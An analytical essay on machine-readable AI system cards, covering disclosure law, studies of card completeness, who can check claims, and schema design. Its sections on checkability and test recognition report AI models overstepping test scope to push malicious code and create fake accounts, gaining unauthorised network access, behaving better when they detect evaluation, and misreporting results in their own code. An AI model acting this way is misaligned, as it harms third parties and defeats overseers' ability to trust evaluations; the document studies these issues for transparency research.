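| SB 53 | A missing report; a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about following the company's framework | Not required |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Missing documentation; misleading answers to the Commission | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Missing documentation; misleading information given to authorities | Public database entries only |
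| FTC Act | A statement or omission likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them | Not required |

The FTC Act covers a wider range of statements than SB 53 does. An inflated coding score could count as deceptive if customers relied on it to choose a model. But the Act doesn't require a company to publish a system card. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. The Act's rules on deception would apply to a structured card as they do to a PDF.

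## How complete and checkable AI system cards are

A regulator can punish a false statement in a system card only if somebody can show that it is false. Researchers have studied AI documentation in detail, but mostly by counting the topics it covers rather than testing whether its contents are true.

### What developers leave out

In the largest early study, Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards. According to *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the study found that their quality varied a lot and that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

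*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. It found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, so a program that looked for only one would have missed the information under the other 96. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture. About 65% had something on safety testing, though much of it was superficial.

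The researchers then drew up a 100-point checklist. It gives 25 points to safety evaluations, 20 to critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and 15 to training data. The published table has 36 items, rather than the 23 mentioned in the text. For each item, a program searched the web for documentation and passed what it found to three language models. Each model labelled the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label decided the score. Scoring 50 AI models this way cost less than $3.

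xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta came out at about 80%, and most providers fell below 60%. The biggest gaps were in safety topics worth four points each, on which the 50 models could lose at most 200 points in total. They lost 148 on tests for deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 on child safety.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a different checklist and reached very different results. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions and gave xAI 14 out of 100. The two teams may have looked at different models, since the Index covered Grok 3 and the Atlas's review of leading models covered Grok 4.1, but the choice of questions probably matters more. The Index has 34 questions about what went into a model, such as data, computing power and labour, and xAI scored at most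 three points on them. The Atlas gives nearly half its points to safety.

The average score on the Index was 41, and IBM had the highest, at 95. Its most useful results for system cards concern tests.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
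| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Results of tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |

Three times as many companies reported capability scores as reported risks. This isn't surprising, since good scores help sell a model, while published risks can be used against the company in court. Very few companies gave outsiders what they would need to repeat the capability or risk tests exactly.

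The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, left only nine unchanged, and made some of the rest stricter. There were still some real reversals. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The scores also depend partly on how much effort companies put into responding. The average rose by nearly 10 points after companies replied to their draft results, often with clarifications or corrections.

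Ethics guidelines set a harder standard. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compiled 43 requirements, mainly from 26 guidelines, and checked ten Hugging Face cards against them. Together, five cards from a group that earlier researchers had praised met only 13 of the requirements, and five cards for trending models met 11. All ten included some information about the quality of the model's data, training or results, but only one reported an audit. The sample is small, and some of the requirements suit a finished product better than a component. For example, one card describes a speech recognition model that other developers build into their own software, so its creators can't say how those developers will tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

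Public information about finished AI products is also incomplete. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to complete 45 fields for each of 30 AI agents, such as ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across all the agents, and only four agents had safety evaluations of their own. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the researchers deliberately left out information about the underlying model. An agent with empty safety fields may therefore use a model whose developer has tested it thoroughly. However, a system card for Claude can't describe the tools and permissions that another company has added to it.

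### Complete cards can still be false

None of these studies was designed to check whether the documents were true. A developer could earn all four points on the checklist from Mamirov and colleagues by inventing a detailed account of its child safety tests. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and companies' replies and did not test the agents' behaviour.

Completeness and accuracy can conflict. MetaGAI (Zhang and colleagues) compared cards that language models wrote from research papers with reference cards that also drew on each project's code and Hugging Face page. The study found a trade-off between filling in more fields and staying faithful to the evidence. This result applies to machine-written cards, but any developers who get credit for each completed field also have some reason to guess when they lack information.

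Corrections are better evidence about accuracy than completeness scores are. Anthropic's correction of the effort setting in the Claude Fable 5 card, for example, wouldn't have changed the card's score on any of these checklists. But somebody has to notice an error before it can be corrected, and for many claims only a few people could.

### Who could check each claim

The claims below come from Anthropic's recent cards and announcements. They differ in who could find out whether they are true.

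| Claim | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | Outsiders with ordinary access | The model, the test tasks and the settings |
| Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon | Outsiders with special access | The model without its usual safeguards, and expert testers |
| Fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs involved workarounds of safety controls | Only the developer | The outputs and the rule for counting workarounds |
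| The risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 is low | Nobody, as a matter of fact | An agreed meaning of "low" |

Cognition, which wrote FrontierCode, could rerun the test with an ordinary customer's access to Fable 5.2. Its result would probably differ a little from 49.1%, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A large difference would mean that the score was wrong or that the two companies used different settings.

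Rerunning a test can't show whether the answers were in the model's training data. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 tasks were in the training data, and the model solves all 20 of those, plus 30 of the other 80. It scores 50%, and anyone who repeats the test will get about the same result, but it solves only 37.5% of the unfamiliar tasks. To detect this from the records, a buyer would need to know how much the test and training data overlapped, which none of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed.

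Safety tests are harder to repeat because the developer has to provide a version of the model with its safeguards off. An ordinary customer who asked Fable for help with a biological weapon should trigger those safeguards, so the answers would reveal little about what the model could do without them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had access of this kind when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software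 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

AISI published those results itself, so readers didn't have to rely on the developer's account. But a developer can usually choose which outsiders get special access, and readers may not know whom it chose. In the Transparency Index, only five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

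Even special access to a model isn't enough to check facts about a company's own operations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a separate report rather than a system card, provides an example. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests meant to be simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 records of test runs for such cases.

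In August, while gathering files to share with the evaluator METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some records, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The original count of three appears to have been an honest mistake, but a reader had no way to detect it. Preparing for an outside review led to the correction, which is some evidence that such reviews can improve accuracy even before the reviewer reads anything.

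Training data is usually just as hard to check, even for models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This is partly a choice, since IBM scored a point on every question about data in the Transparency Index, including whether a third party had direct access to it. If a company opened its training data or incident records to an auditor, an outsider could check claims that only the company can check now.

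Unless Anthropic's internal documents contradict it, the "low" risk rating for Mythos 5.2 is an opinion, even if a careful one. Two experts could read every internal record, agree on all the test results and still disagree about the rating. Later events wouldn't settle the question either, since a serious accident can happen even when the risk is low, and a dangerous model may go a year without one. An auditor could check the figures behind the rating and whether Anthropic had followed its own procedure. If the internal documents rated the risk as high, the published rating would clearly be misleading, and a regulator could act on that.

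### Models that recognise tests

A safety score can be correct but misleading about how a model behaves in use. Developers test a model in invented situations, for example by giving it a task at an imaginary company and an opportunity to break the rules. The result is useful only if the model would do roughly the same in a real company. If it behaves differently because it detects the test, the score mostly describes its behaviour in tests.

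Models now very often recognise that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test cases, the measured rate is:

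0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, the rate in use is:

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.2%

The system card would accurately report 2.7%, but customers would see nearly seven times as many violations. If suspicion didn't change the model's behaviour, the two rates would be equal and the 96% wouldn't matter. Knowing how recognition changes behaviour is therefore much more important than knowing how often recognition happens.

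Outsiders have begun to measure whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

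The author spent a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and has since become less sure how to interpret it. The extra line may also have acted as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. But people with ordinary access to a released model can run this check, and it gives a rough estimate of the effect's size in one setting.

Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a larger set of tests, compared with about 30% for the next best model, so the same author initially thought it was remarkably honest. A closer look showed that the grading software was right to flag some cases that had looked like grading errors, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The model also took shortcuts on a task from an established public benchmark, which wasn't designed as a trap. Its low rate of cheating in the first set of tests was therefore a poor guide to its behavior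 in the second.

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. After the hacking incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model thought nothing was real.

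Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Better training would be good news for customers, but greater awareness of evaluation might make no difference to how the models behave at work. Reading a model's written reasoning could help to distinguish between the two explanations. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

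Anthropic discloses this limit itself. Its card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of the transcripts in one set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it had recognised a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic's figure is lower than AISI's 96% partly because it counts only cases where recognition appeared to affect what the model did. The company also acknowledges that recognition reduces its confidence in the safety results.

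This answers any charge of concealment but omits the figure readers need most. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credits the company with measuring recognition and admitting that it matters, but objects that the card gives little or no information about how recognition changes the model's behaviour. The 43% figure doesn't show whether recognition usually made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A customer who read the invented model's score of 2.7% alongside such a warning would know to be cautious, but couldn't tell whether to expect violations in 3% of real tasks or in 18%.

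## Who would read a machine-readable system card

A hospital choosing a model would look for different facts in a system card than an insurer deciding whether to cover the hospital. Six kinds of relying party might use a machine-readable card, and most of them could refuse something the developer or its customers want.

| Relying party | Decision | Fields that could change it | What it can refuse |
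|---|---|---|---|
| Company buying or deploying a model | Which model to use, and for what | Unsupported uses, known hazards, licence | The purchase |
| Cloud or model-hosting platform | Whether to offer a model | Licence, missing safety tests | A listing |
| Regulator | Whom to investigate | Date of the risk assessment, model version | Access to the market, under some laws |
| Insurer | Whether to cover a company's use of AI, and at what price | Past incidents, safeguards | Cover |
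| Researcher | Which models to study or compare | Scores, test settings | Nothing the developer depends on |
| AI agent | Which tool or other agent to call | Skills, permissions | The call |

A party that could refuse may never open the file, so the evidence on who reads such data matters more than the last column.

### Companies that buy and deploy models

Several departments of one company might read the same card, even just for its fields on training data. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect engineers to check whether they have the right to use the data, product managers to look for restrictions on use, and legal and purchasing staff to check that the product is lawful.

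The closest thing that companies already exchange is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When somebody finds a flaw in one component, a company can search its SBOMs for the products that contain it. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to the list. For an invented product, part of one might say:

```
model:           claims-reader-2
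supplier:        Example AI
derived_from:    open-base-7b
dataset:         insurance-letters-2025
dataset_origin:  unknown
```

If researchers discover that someone tampered with open-base-7b, an insurance company that runs claims-reader-2, which is built on it, can use the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) to find out within minutes that its model is affected. The AIBOM doesn't cover how the model behaves, which is the part of a system card that the test results cover.

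The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe AI components. SPDX added AI fields in version 3.0 in April 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility*. But companies haven't agreed on what an AIBOM should contain. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published 48 "minimum elements" in 2026 and described them as "not mandatory". In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) consider this too weak for a baseline and think the market signals that would drive adoption are immature.

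Some companies are using AIBOMs anyway. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally, possibly to prepare for government requirements. Several security firms sell tools for making them. Neither Friedman and Leiserson nor VentureBeat gives an adoption rate, though VentureBeat says it is well below the rate for ordinary SBOMs.

Ordinary SBOMs therefore offer better evidence on whether buyers read such files. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 334 organisations for *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). It found that 78% had started to adopt SBOMs and 74% had at least partly automated producing them. The figures for buyers are much lower.

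| Question about SBOMs | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often do manufacturers supply one with off-the-shelf software you buy? | Never 39%, rarely 39%, always 2% |
| Do your contracts oblige suppliers to provide one? | Yes, 10% |
| Which teams mainly use them? | Security 34%, development 34%, legal and compliance 15%, procurement 5% |
| Is there a gap between producing and using them? | Significant 23%, moderate 44%, none 7% |

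The EU's Cyber Resilience Act explains much of the difference. The Act, which applies in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers to keep an SBOM for each product with digital elements and show it to the authorities on request, but doesn't require them to give it to customers. Of the organisations surveyed, 43% said the Act had significantly accelerated their spending on SBOM tools.

About two thirds of the respondents were large organisations and more than 80% were companies the Act directly affects, so businesses in general probably use SBOMs less than the respondents do. The survey suggests that purchasing departments are unlikely to be the first to read system cards. Security teams seem more likely, since finding and fixing vulnerabilities was the most common use of SBOMs. The most useful fields for them would be the exact model version and its known hazards, since a score of 49.1%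 on a coding test wouldn't help them respond to an incident.

### Platforms that host models and datasets

A model-hosting platform can refuse an upload or generate a structured file from what the developer supplies. Hugging Face's model pages give an idea of how complete such files would be. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of nearly 3 million public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran a tool from OWASP, a software security foundation, that turns a model's page into an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

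| Information in the generated file | Share of models |
|---|---|
| A description | 99.99% |
| A description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Because the researchers generated these files, the percentages measure how much information the tool could find, not how many developers publish AIBOMs. The average file scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. That score includes full marks for required fields, such as a serial number, which the tool filled in for every model.

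The first two rows of the table show that counting filled fields can overstate how much the files disclose. Almost every file had something under "description", but only 211 of the 97,940 had more than placeholder text.

The zero for intended use probably reflects the tool more than the developers. In *AI Model Cards*, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 popular model cards from four platforms in April 2025 and found some information about intended use in 69 of them. Only 39 cards described the training data, and only 13 discussed safety. Five of the Hugging Face cards were mostly empty, although the researchers had picked from the platform's most downloaded and most liked models.

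Mehraj and colleagues want software to use model cards to check whether a whole system complies with regulations. They found earlier attempts to make the cards machine-readable, but no work on making them useful to tools that design such systems.

Datasets have a more successful format, called Croissant. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and columns, the type of data in each column, and the licence. An extension covers matters such as how people collected and labelled the data. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of datasets across Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Google Dataset Search have adopted the format.

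Most dataset owners didn't have to do much to reach that figure, because Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate the Croissant file once someone uploads the data. Common machine-learning tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow Datasets can then load the data without special code for each dataset, and search engines can index it. Al Attrach and colleagues showed that checking a dataset against its Croissant file reveals a missing file or a renamed column before anyone trains a model on it.

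This is the clearest case among the AI formats of software reading a disclosure and acting on it. But it mostly concerns structure, since a program can load the data without information about whether the people who labelled it were suitable for the job.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a Croissant file with new datasets, and in 2026 it made the harder responsible-AI fields compulsory as well, according to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who want to publish there have a strong reason to comply, much as publishers did when Google's buying tool began to enforce ads.txt. In surveys after the 2025 acceptance decisions, 16% of authors said they had had trouble with submission, mainly because of hosting restrictions and the Croissant file. The requirement will lead to many more completed fields, but reviewers may not consider them when judging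 a paper.

Cloud companies that sell access to other firms' models could also refuse to list a model without a structured card, though they would risk losing a popular model to a competitor. A small developer that depends on the platform for customers would probably comply, while the largest laboratories would have more room to negotiate.

### Regulators and insurers

A regulator with 50 system cards in the same format could quickly list every developer whose risk assessment is older than its latest model, and ask each one for an explanation. The Cyber Resilience Act gives authorities a comparable right to request SBOMs. In ENISA's survey, 21% of organisations said they had invested in automating the inclusion of SBOMs in the technical documentation for authorities. This shows that companies expect regulators to ask for the files, but not what regulators will do with them. With hospital price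 files, the US government has mostly checked whether hospitals published the required information, and has hardly tested the prices.

Governments may have more influence as customers. Friedman and Leiserson point to a US law under which government contractors must certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. An equivalent rule for AI could depend on a single field, such as the "derived_from" line in the example above. A supplier that couldn't fill in that field would lose the contract, even if nobody in the government read the rest of the card.

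An insurer decides whether to cover losses from a company's use of AI, what to charge and what to exclude. It has a financial interest in accurate information because it pays the claims. Suppose a law firm wants cover for mistakes by an AI system that drafts contracts. A record of earlier incidents with that system could change the price, and evidence that the developer had removed a safeguard could lead the insurer to refuse cover.

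However, the system card would have been written by the developer, not the law firm applying for the policy. The insurer would also need the firm's records to find out which version of the system it used and whether it had left the safeguards on.

It's unclear how many insurers ask for such records now. The payment card industry's security standard is a precedent for private rules of this kind. It requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a similar requirement could extend to models and datasets. An insurer could make such an inventory a condition of cover.

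### Researchers

Researchers are the easiest readers to find. Erfan and colleagues processed almost 98,000 model pages, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Pokémon-style cards both began with people reading what companies had published. A structured card would save them a lot of work. To compare coding scores, for example, they could select only results that used the same test version and effort setting.

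Researchers can't block a sale or a listing, but a critical study can embarrass a company or give a regulator a starting point. Much of the research so far is about the quality of the documentation itself, as it was with privacy labels. This is good evidence that researchers would download the files, but it does little to show that the files would affect anyone's choice of model.

### AI agents

An AI agent may have to choose between other agents or tools while it works, with no person looking at the options. Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives it a file to read. An agent's owner publishes an Agent Card, a short JSON file at a fixed address on the owner's website that says where other programs can reach the agent and what it can do. An invented one might include:

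```
name:     Example Flights
address:  flights.example/agent
skills:   search_flights, book_flight
```

An assistant that has to book a flight could read several such cards, reject any without book_flight and send its request to one of the remaining agents. If that agent's card gives the wrong address or lists a skill the agent doesn't have, the request fails and the agent's owner loses business. But the request could still succeed if the card falsely said that the agent deletes passengers' data afterwards. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes the attributes in an Agent Card as self-declared and proposes a rival format, AgentFacts, with signed statements and room for attributes that a third party has audited.

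Few Agent Cards are public so far. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This suggests that an assistant searching the open web would rarely find a card. It isn't an adoption rate among agents, because most domains have no agent to describe and companies can also use the protocol inside their own networks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, similarly lets agents discover external tools and call them through interfaces with a defined schema. An agent has to read a tool's description to call the tool correctly. To choose the safer of two tools, it also needs an instruction from its owner to consider safety and a reliable safety field to check.

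Other files set rules for how agents should treat a website. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose one that could, for instance, let agents press a site's "Post" button up to ten times an hour. They acknowledge that a file can't make an agent's owner want to cooperate, but it helps owners and websites coordinate when their interests are already compatible. They give the same explanation for why search engines generally respect robots.txt.

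### Whether language models make a fixed format unnecessary

When P3P's designers chose a fixed vocabulary, software had no good way to read a privacy policy written in prose. A current language model can read a 210-page system card and answer questions about it. Developers don't have to agree on a format first, and the method also works on cards they published years ago. A school can ask the language model how the AI system described in a card talks to children about self-harm, even if no standards committee thought to include a field for that. The answer can also explain the caveats to a result, which a yes-or-no field would omit.

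Reading this way is also cheap. Mamirov and colleagues paid less than six cents per AI model to have its documentation scored. If readers can do that themselves, developers may reasonably ask why they should maintain a second, machine-readable version of every card.

The most relevant accuracy measurements come from Arda and colleagues, who tested how well language models could fill in 30 Croissant fields from papers about datasets. They had people check the reference answers for 102 papers and used 88 of those papers in the final test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.709 out of 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.665, and Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, at 0.391. Splitting the work into several steps or among specialised agents made the results worse.

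A score of 0.709 doesn't mean that 29% of the answers were false, because short fields such as the licence had to match the correct answer closely and long answers that were partly right got half marks. The human checks give a better idea of what goes wrong. People compared an earlier model's answers with the papers and judged them fully correct in 83% of ratings. Among the rest, 43% were incomplete and about 20% had the right information in the wrong field. Fewer than 10% were made up, or about 1.6% of all ratings. These results may be slightly too favourable, since people who see an answer first are more inclined to accept it.

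Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when models wrote model cards from research papers. The best model rarely made things up but left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards. Also giving it the project's code documentation and Hugging Face page made almost no difference. Most models in that study were small or cheap, and neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

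Better models won't remove all the errors. In the Croissant test, people couldn't agree on who counted as a dataset's "publisher". Some chose the site that hosted it, others the conference or the authors' employer, so the schema has to define the term. For 28% of the fields that people had checked, the answer was missing from the papers, and even a model that reads prose perfectly can't report what a developer left out. Scores depended on how thoroughly the authors had documented the dataset, not on the length of the paper.

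A fixed format leaves less room for interpretation than prose. Suppose a system card says, "We assessed risks to children and found performance broadly in line with earlier versions." One buyer's model might record that the system passed its child safety tests, and another's might record that the result was unclear. Both readings are defensible. If the schema has a field called child_safety_test with the values pass, fail and not_run, the developer has to choose one. If that choice is false, the developer can't blame the customer's software for misreading a paragraph, and a regulator would find it easier to show that the statement was misleading.

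The argument about omissions is a little weaker. Anyone can give a language model a list of questions and have it mark the ones that a card doesn't answer, which is roughly how Mamirov and colleagues found so little about child safety. Readers need a shared list for that, but developers don't have to fill it in. The reader still can't discover why an answer is missing. The developer may have skipped the test, or run it and disliked the result. If the field were compulsory, the developer would have to say which, or lie. Friedman and Leiserson make a related proposal for AIBOMs, that a supplier should explicitly record when it doesn't know a dataset's origin or won't reveal it. They expect such gaps to be common, because many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret.

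A fixed format ensures none of this if its fields accept any text, as with the placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face. It can also cover only the risks that its designers thought of, so people will still need prose, and language models to search it, for everything else. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers also publish 20 to 30 essential fields as JSON, even though their own program reads prose cheaply.

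Some of those fields can be filled in more directly than by extracting the answer from prose. Al Attrach and colleagues' tool builds Croissant files from the data itself, and its descriptions of the columns and other technical details agreed with reference versions 97–100% of the time. This was an easier task than interpreting a paper, so the figure isn't comparable with 0.709. An AI developer could similarly fill in test results and version numbers from its own records, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose, instead of leaving customers' models to extract them from a PDF. For facts that exist only in prose, a language model could draft the record and the developer could correct it before publishing it as its own statement.

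## How to design a machine-readable system card

P3P, ads.txt and the app stores' privacy labels suggest eight rules for designing a machine-readable system card. Following them produces a much shorter file than most proposals describe and leaves the rest of the card in prose. Every rule has a drawback, and none of them prevents false statements.

### Start with one gatekeeper's decision

A designer should pick a decision that a named gatekeeper will make and include only the fields that decision needs. Adoption of ads.txt rose from 12.8% to 44% in about six weeks around Google's announcement that its buying tool would refuse unlisted sellers. P3P had a far richer vocabulary than ads.txt, but the only major browser that acted on P3P ignored the full policies.

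Suppose a bank will consider an AI coding assistant only if its model scores at least 45% on FrontierCode 2.0. The bank needs the score, the exact model and test, the settings and a way to check the result. It doesn't need to know how much energy training used, so the first version of the schema can leave that out.

This is hard on readers who can't refuse anything, such as researchers, because their questions may never get a field. A more serious objection is that the gatekeeper may write a bad rule. Internet Explorer blocked some accurate policies and accepted the word AMZN as a policy. A gatekeeper can catch such mistakes early by testing its rule on invented records, including one from an honest company with poor results and one full of nonsense. The rule needs rewriting if the nonsense record does better than the honest one.

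### Reject errors but accept honest gaps

Software should refuse a record that has an empty required field or a value the schema doesn't allow. Internet Explorer let through about 98% of the compact policies with detectable errors. Buyers who use ads.txt, by contrast, look for an exact match, and 99.83% of the lines in Wakefield's sample were valid. Mavračić's schema for Policy Cards already rejects a card that lacks any of ten sections or contains a field the schema doesn't define.

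Strict checks may lead people to guess when they must fill in a field. Several app developers told researchers that they had changed their answers until Google accepted them. The schema should therefore let a developer say that it has no result to give. The status of a test could be "measured", "not_run", "withheld" or "not_known", much as Friedman and Leiserson propose for gaps in AI bills of materials.

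Giving one of those answers must never leave a developer worse off than publishing no record. If the bank rejected models marked "withheld" but considered models with no record, developers would stop publishing records. The simplest policy is to treat a missing record at least as harshly as the worst honest answer. The bank shouldn't treat "withheld" as a pass either, because a developer could use it to hide a bad result.

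Developers also need fields for qualifying a true result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of the June version of Fable, which declined some questions because of its safeguards. The model ranked at or near the top when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the declined questions in its place, but much lower when testers scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Both rankings were correct, but a schema without a field for the substitute model would force a developer to choose between two misleading numbers, much as P3P's compact policies made the imaginary bookshop appear to sell its customers' addresses.

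Extra fields for qualifications make the schema longer, and a developer could use them to obscure a bad result. Fixed values limit this better than free text does. Strict checks may also lead companies to make false statements in a valid format, as thousands of P3P sites did when they copied a compact policy from a blog. The checks are still worth having because they take little effort and stop the crudest evasions.

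### Put checkable facts in fields and judgments in prose

The best candidates for fields are facts that somebody else also records.

| Fact in the card | Who may have a separate record |
|---|---|
| Score on a public test | The test's maker, if it runs the model too |
| Model version that customers receive | The cloud platform that serves it |
| Finding of an outside evaluation | The evaluator |
| Incident that harmed another organisation | That organisation |

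One audit compared ads.txt files with the exchanges' lists and found that the lists contradicted 29% of the entries marked DIRECT. The lists let anyone with a computer find many of the errors in ads.txt files, though they didn't make the files accurate. Privacy labels have no such list, and in three consecutive tests in 2023, researchers found discrepancies in about 81% of the Android apps they tested.

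A strong objection to this rule is that it favours whatever is easy to check, so a card could end up with twenty coding scores and nothing about biological weapons. Buyers might then give coding scores more weight because their software can read them. The schema can reduce this danger, though not remove it, by requiring the record to link to the prose on each major risk and requiring gatekeepers' software to display those links beside the scores.

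A statement such as "the risk is low" should stay in prose, with a label that marks it as a judgment and names who made it. People can interpret even apparently simple categories in ways that suit them. Some app developers, for example, described advertising data as "app functionality" data. A field with the values low, medium and high would have the same problem, since two companies could both write "low" and mean different things.

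If the fields leave out judgments, a bank can't filter on the statements it may care about most. Its staff could still use a language model to reduce the prose to a rating such as "low". Nobody can prevent that, but the label gives the bank a reason to have a person read the passage first.

### Copy values from test systems, and date them

Wherever possible, a developer should copy fields directly from the systems that build and test the model. Copying can be very accurate for technical details, as Al Attrach and colleagues' dataset tool showed. It could also prevent errors such as the wrong effort setting that Anthropic corrected in its June card.

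The developer should then sign the record. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest in-toto or SLSA, two existing frameworks for signed statements about how a company built its software. Setting this up takes engineering work, and small teams may not have a test system to copy results from. Automation can also spread errors faster. If a test ran with the wrong setting, every record made from it will be wrong, and the signature may make people trust those records more than they should.

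Each record should name an exact model version and have an expiry date. Publishers tend to leave old lines in ads.txt files because they lose nothing by keeping them. In the same audit, 26% of DIRECT entries gave account numbers that the exchange didn't list. If those entries had expired after a year, many would have disappeared without anyone having to notice them.

An old score is still a valid record of what was measured on a given date, so the expiry date should limit only the claim that the score describes the product on sale. Expired records can stay public for researchers while gatekeepers' software ignores them. Renewal also takes work, particularly for a company with dozens of models, so an expiry period of six months or a year is more realistic than a month.

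### A complete record of the FrontierCode score

The record below contains the four fields from the start and everything else a buyer's software would need. The model, test, score, effort, cost and comparison with "max" are real. Most of the rest is invented, including the assumption that Anthropic ran the test itself.

```
schema_version:     1.0
record_id:          example-0001
discloser:          Anthropic
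model:              claude-fable-5-2
safeguards:         on
fallback_model:     none
test:               FrontierCode
test_version:       2.0
test_subset:        all
metric:             weighted score, percent
effort:             xhigh
harness:            claude-code 9.1
attempts_per_task:  5
status:             measured
score:              49.1
margin_95:          2.0
cost_per_task_usd:  14.19
qualification:      scored 45.7 at effort "max"
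run_by:             Anthropic
run_date:           2026-11-03
published:          2026-11-09
expires:            2027-05-09
evidence:           evals.example/0001.zip
evidence_hash:      sha256:4b1e...
counterpart:        Cognition, FrontierCode leaderboard
signature:          Anthropic, key 2026-B, 9f3c...
```

The model field uses the name that programs send to Anthropic's service, claude-fable-5-2 (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). "Harness" means the software that runs the model and gives it tools.

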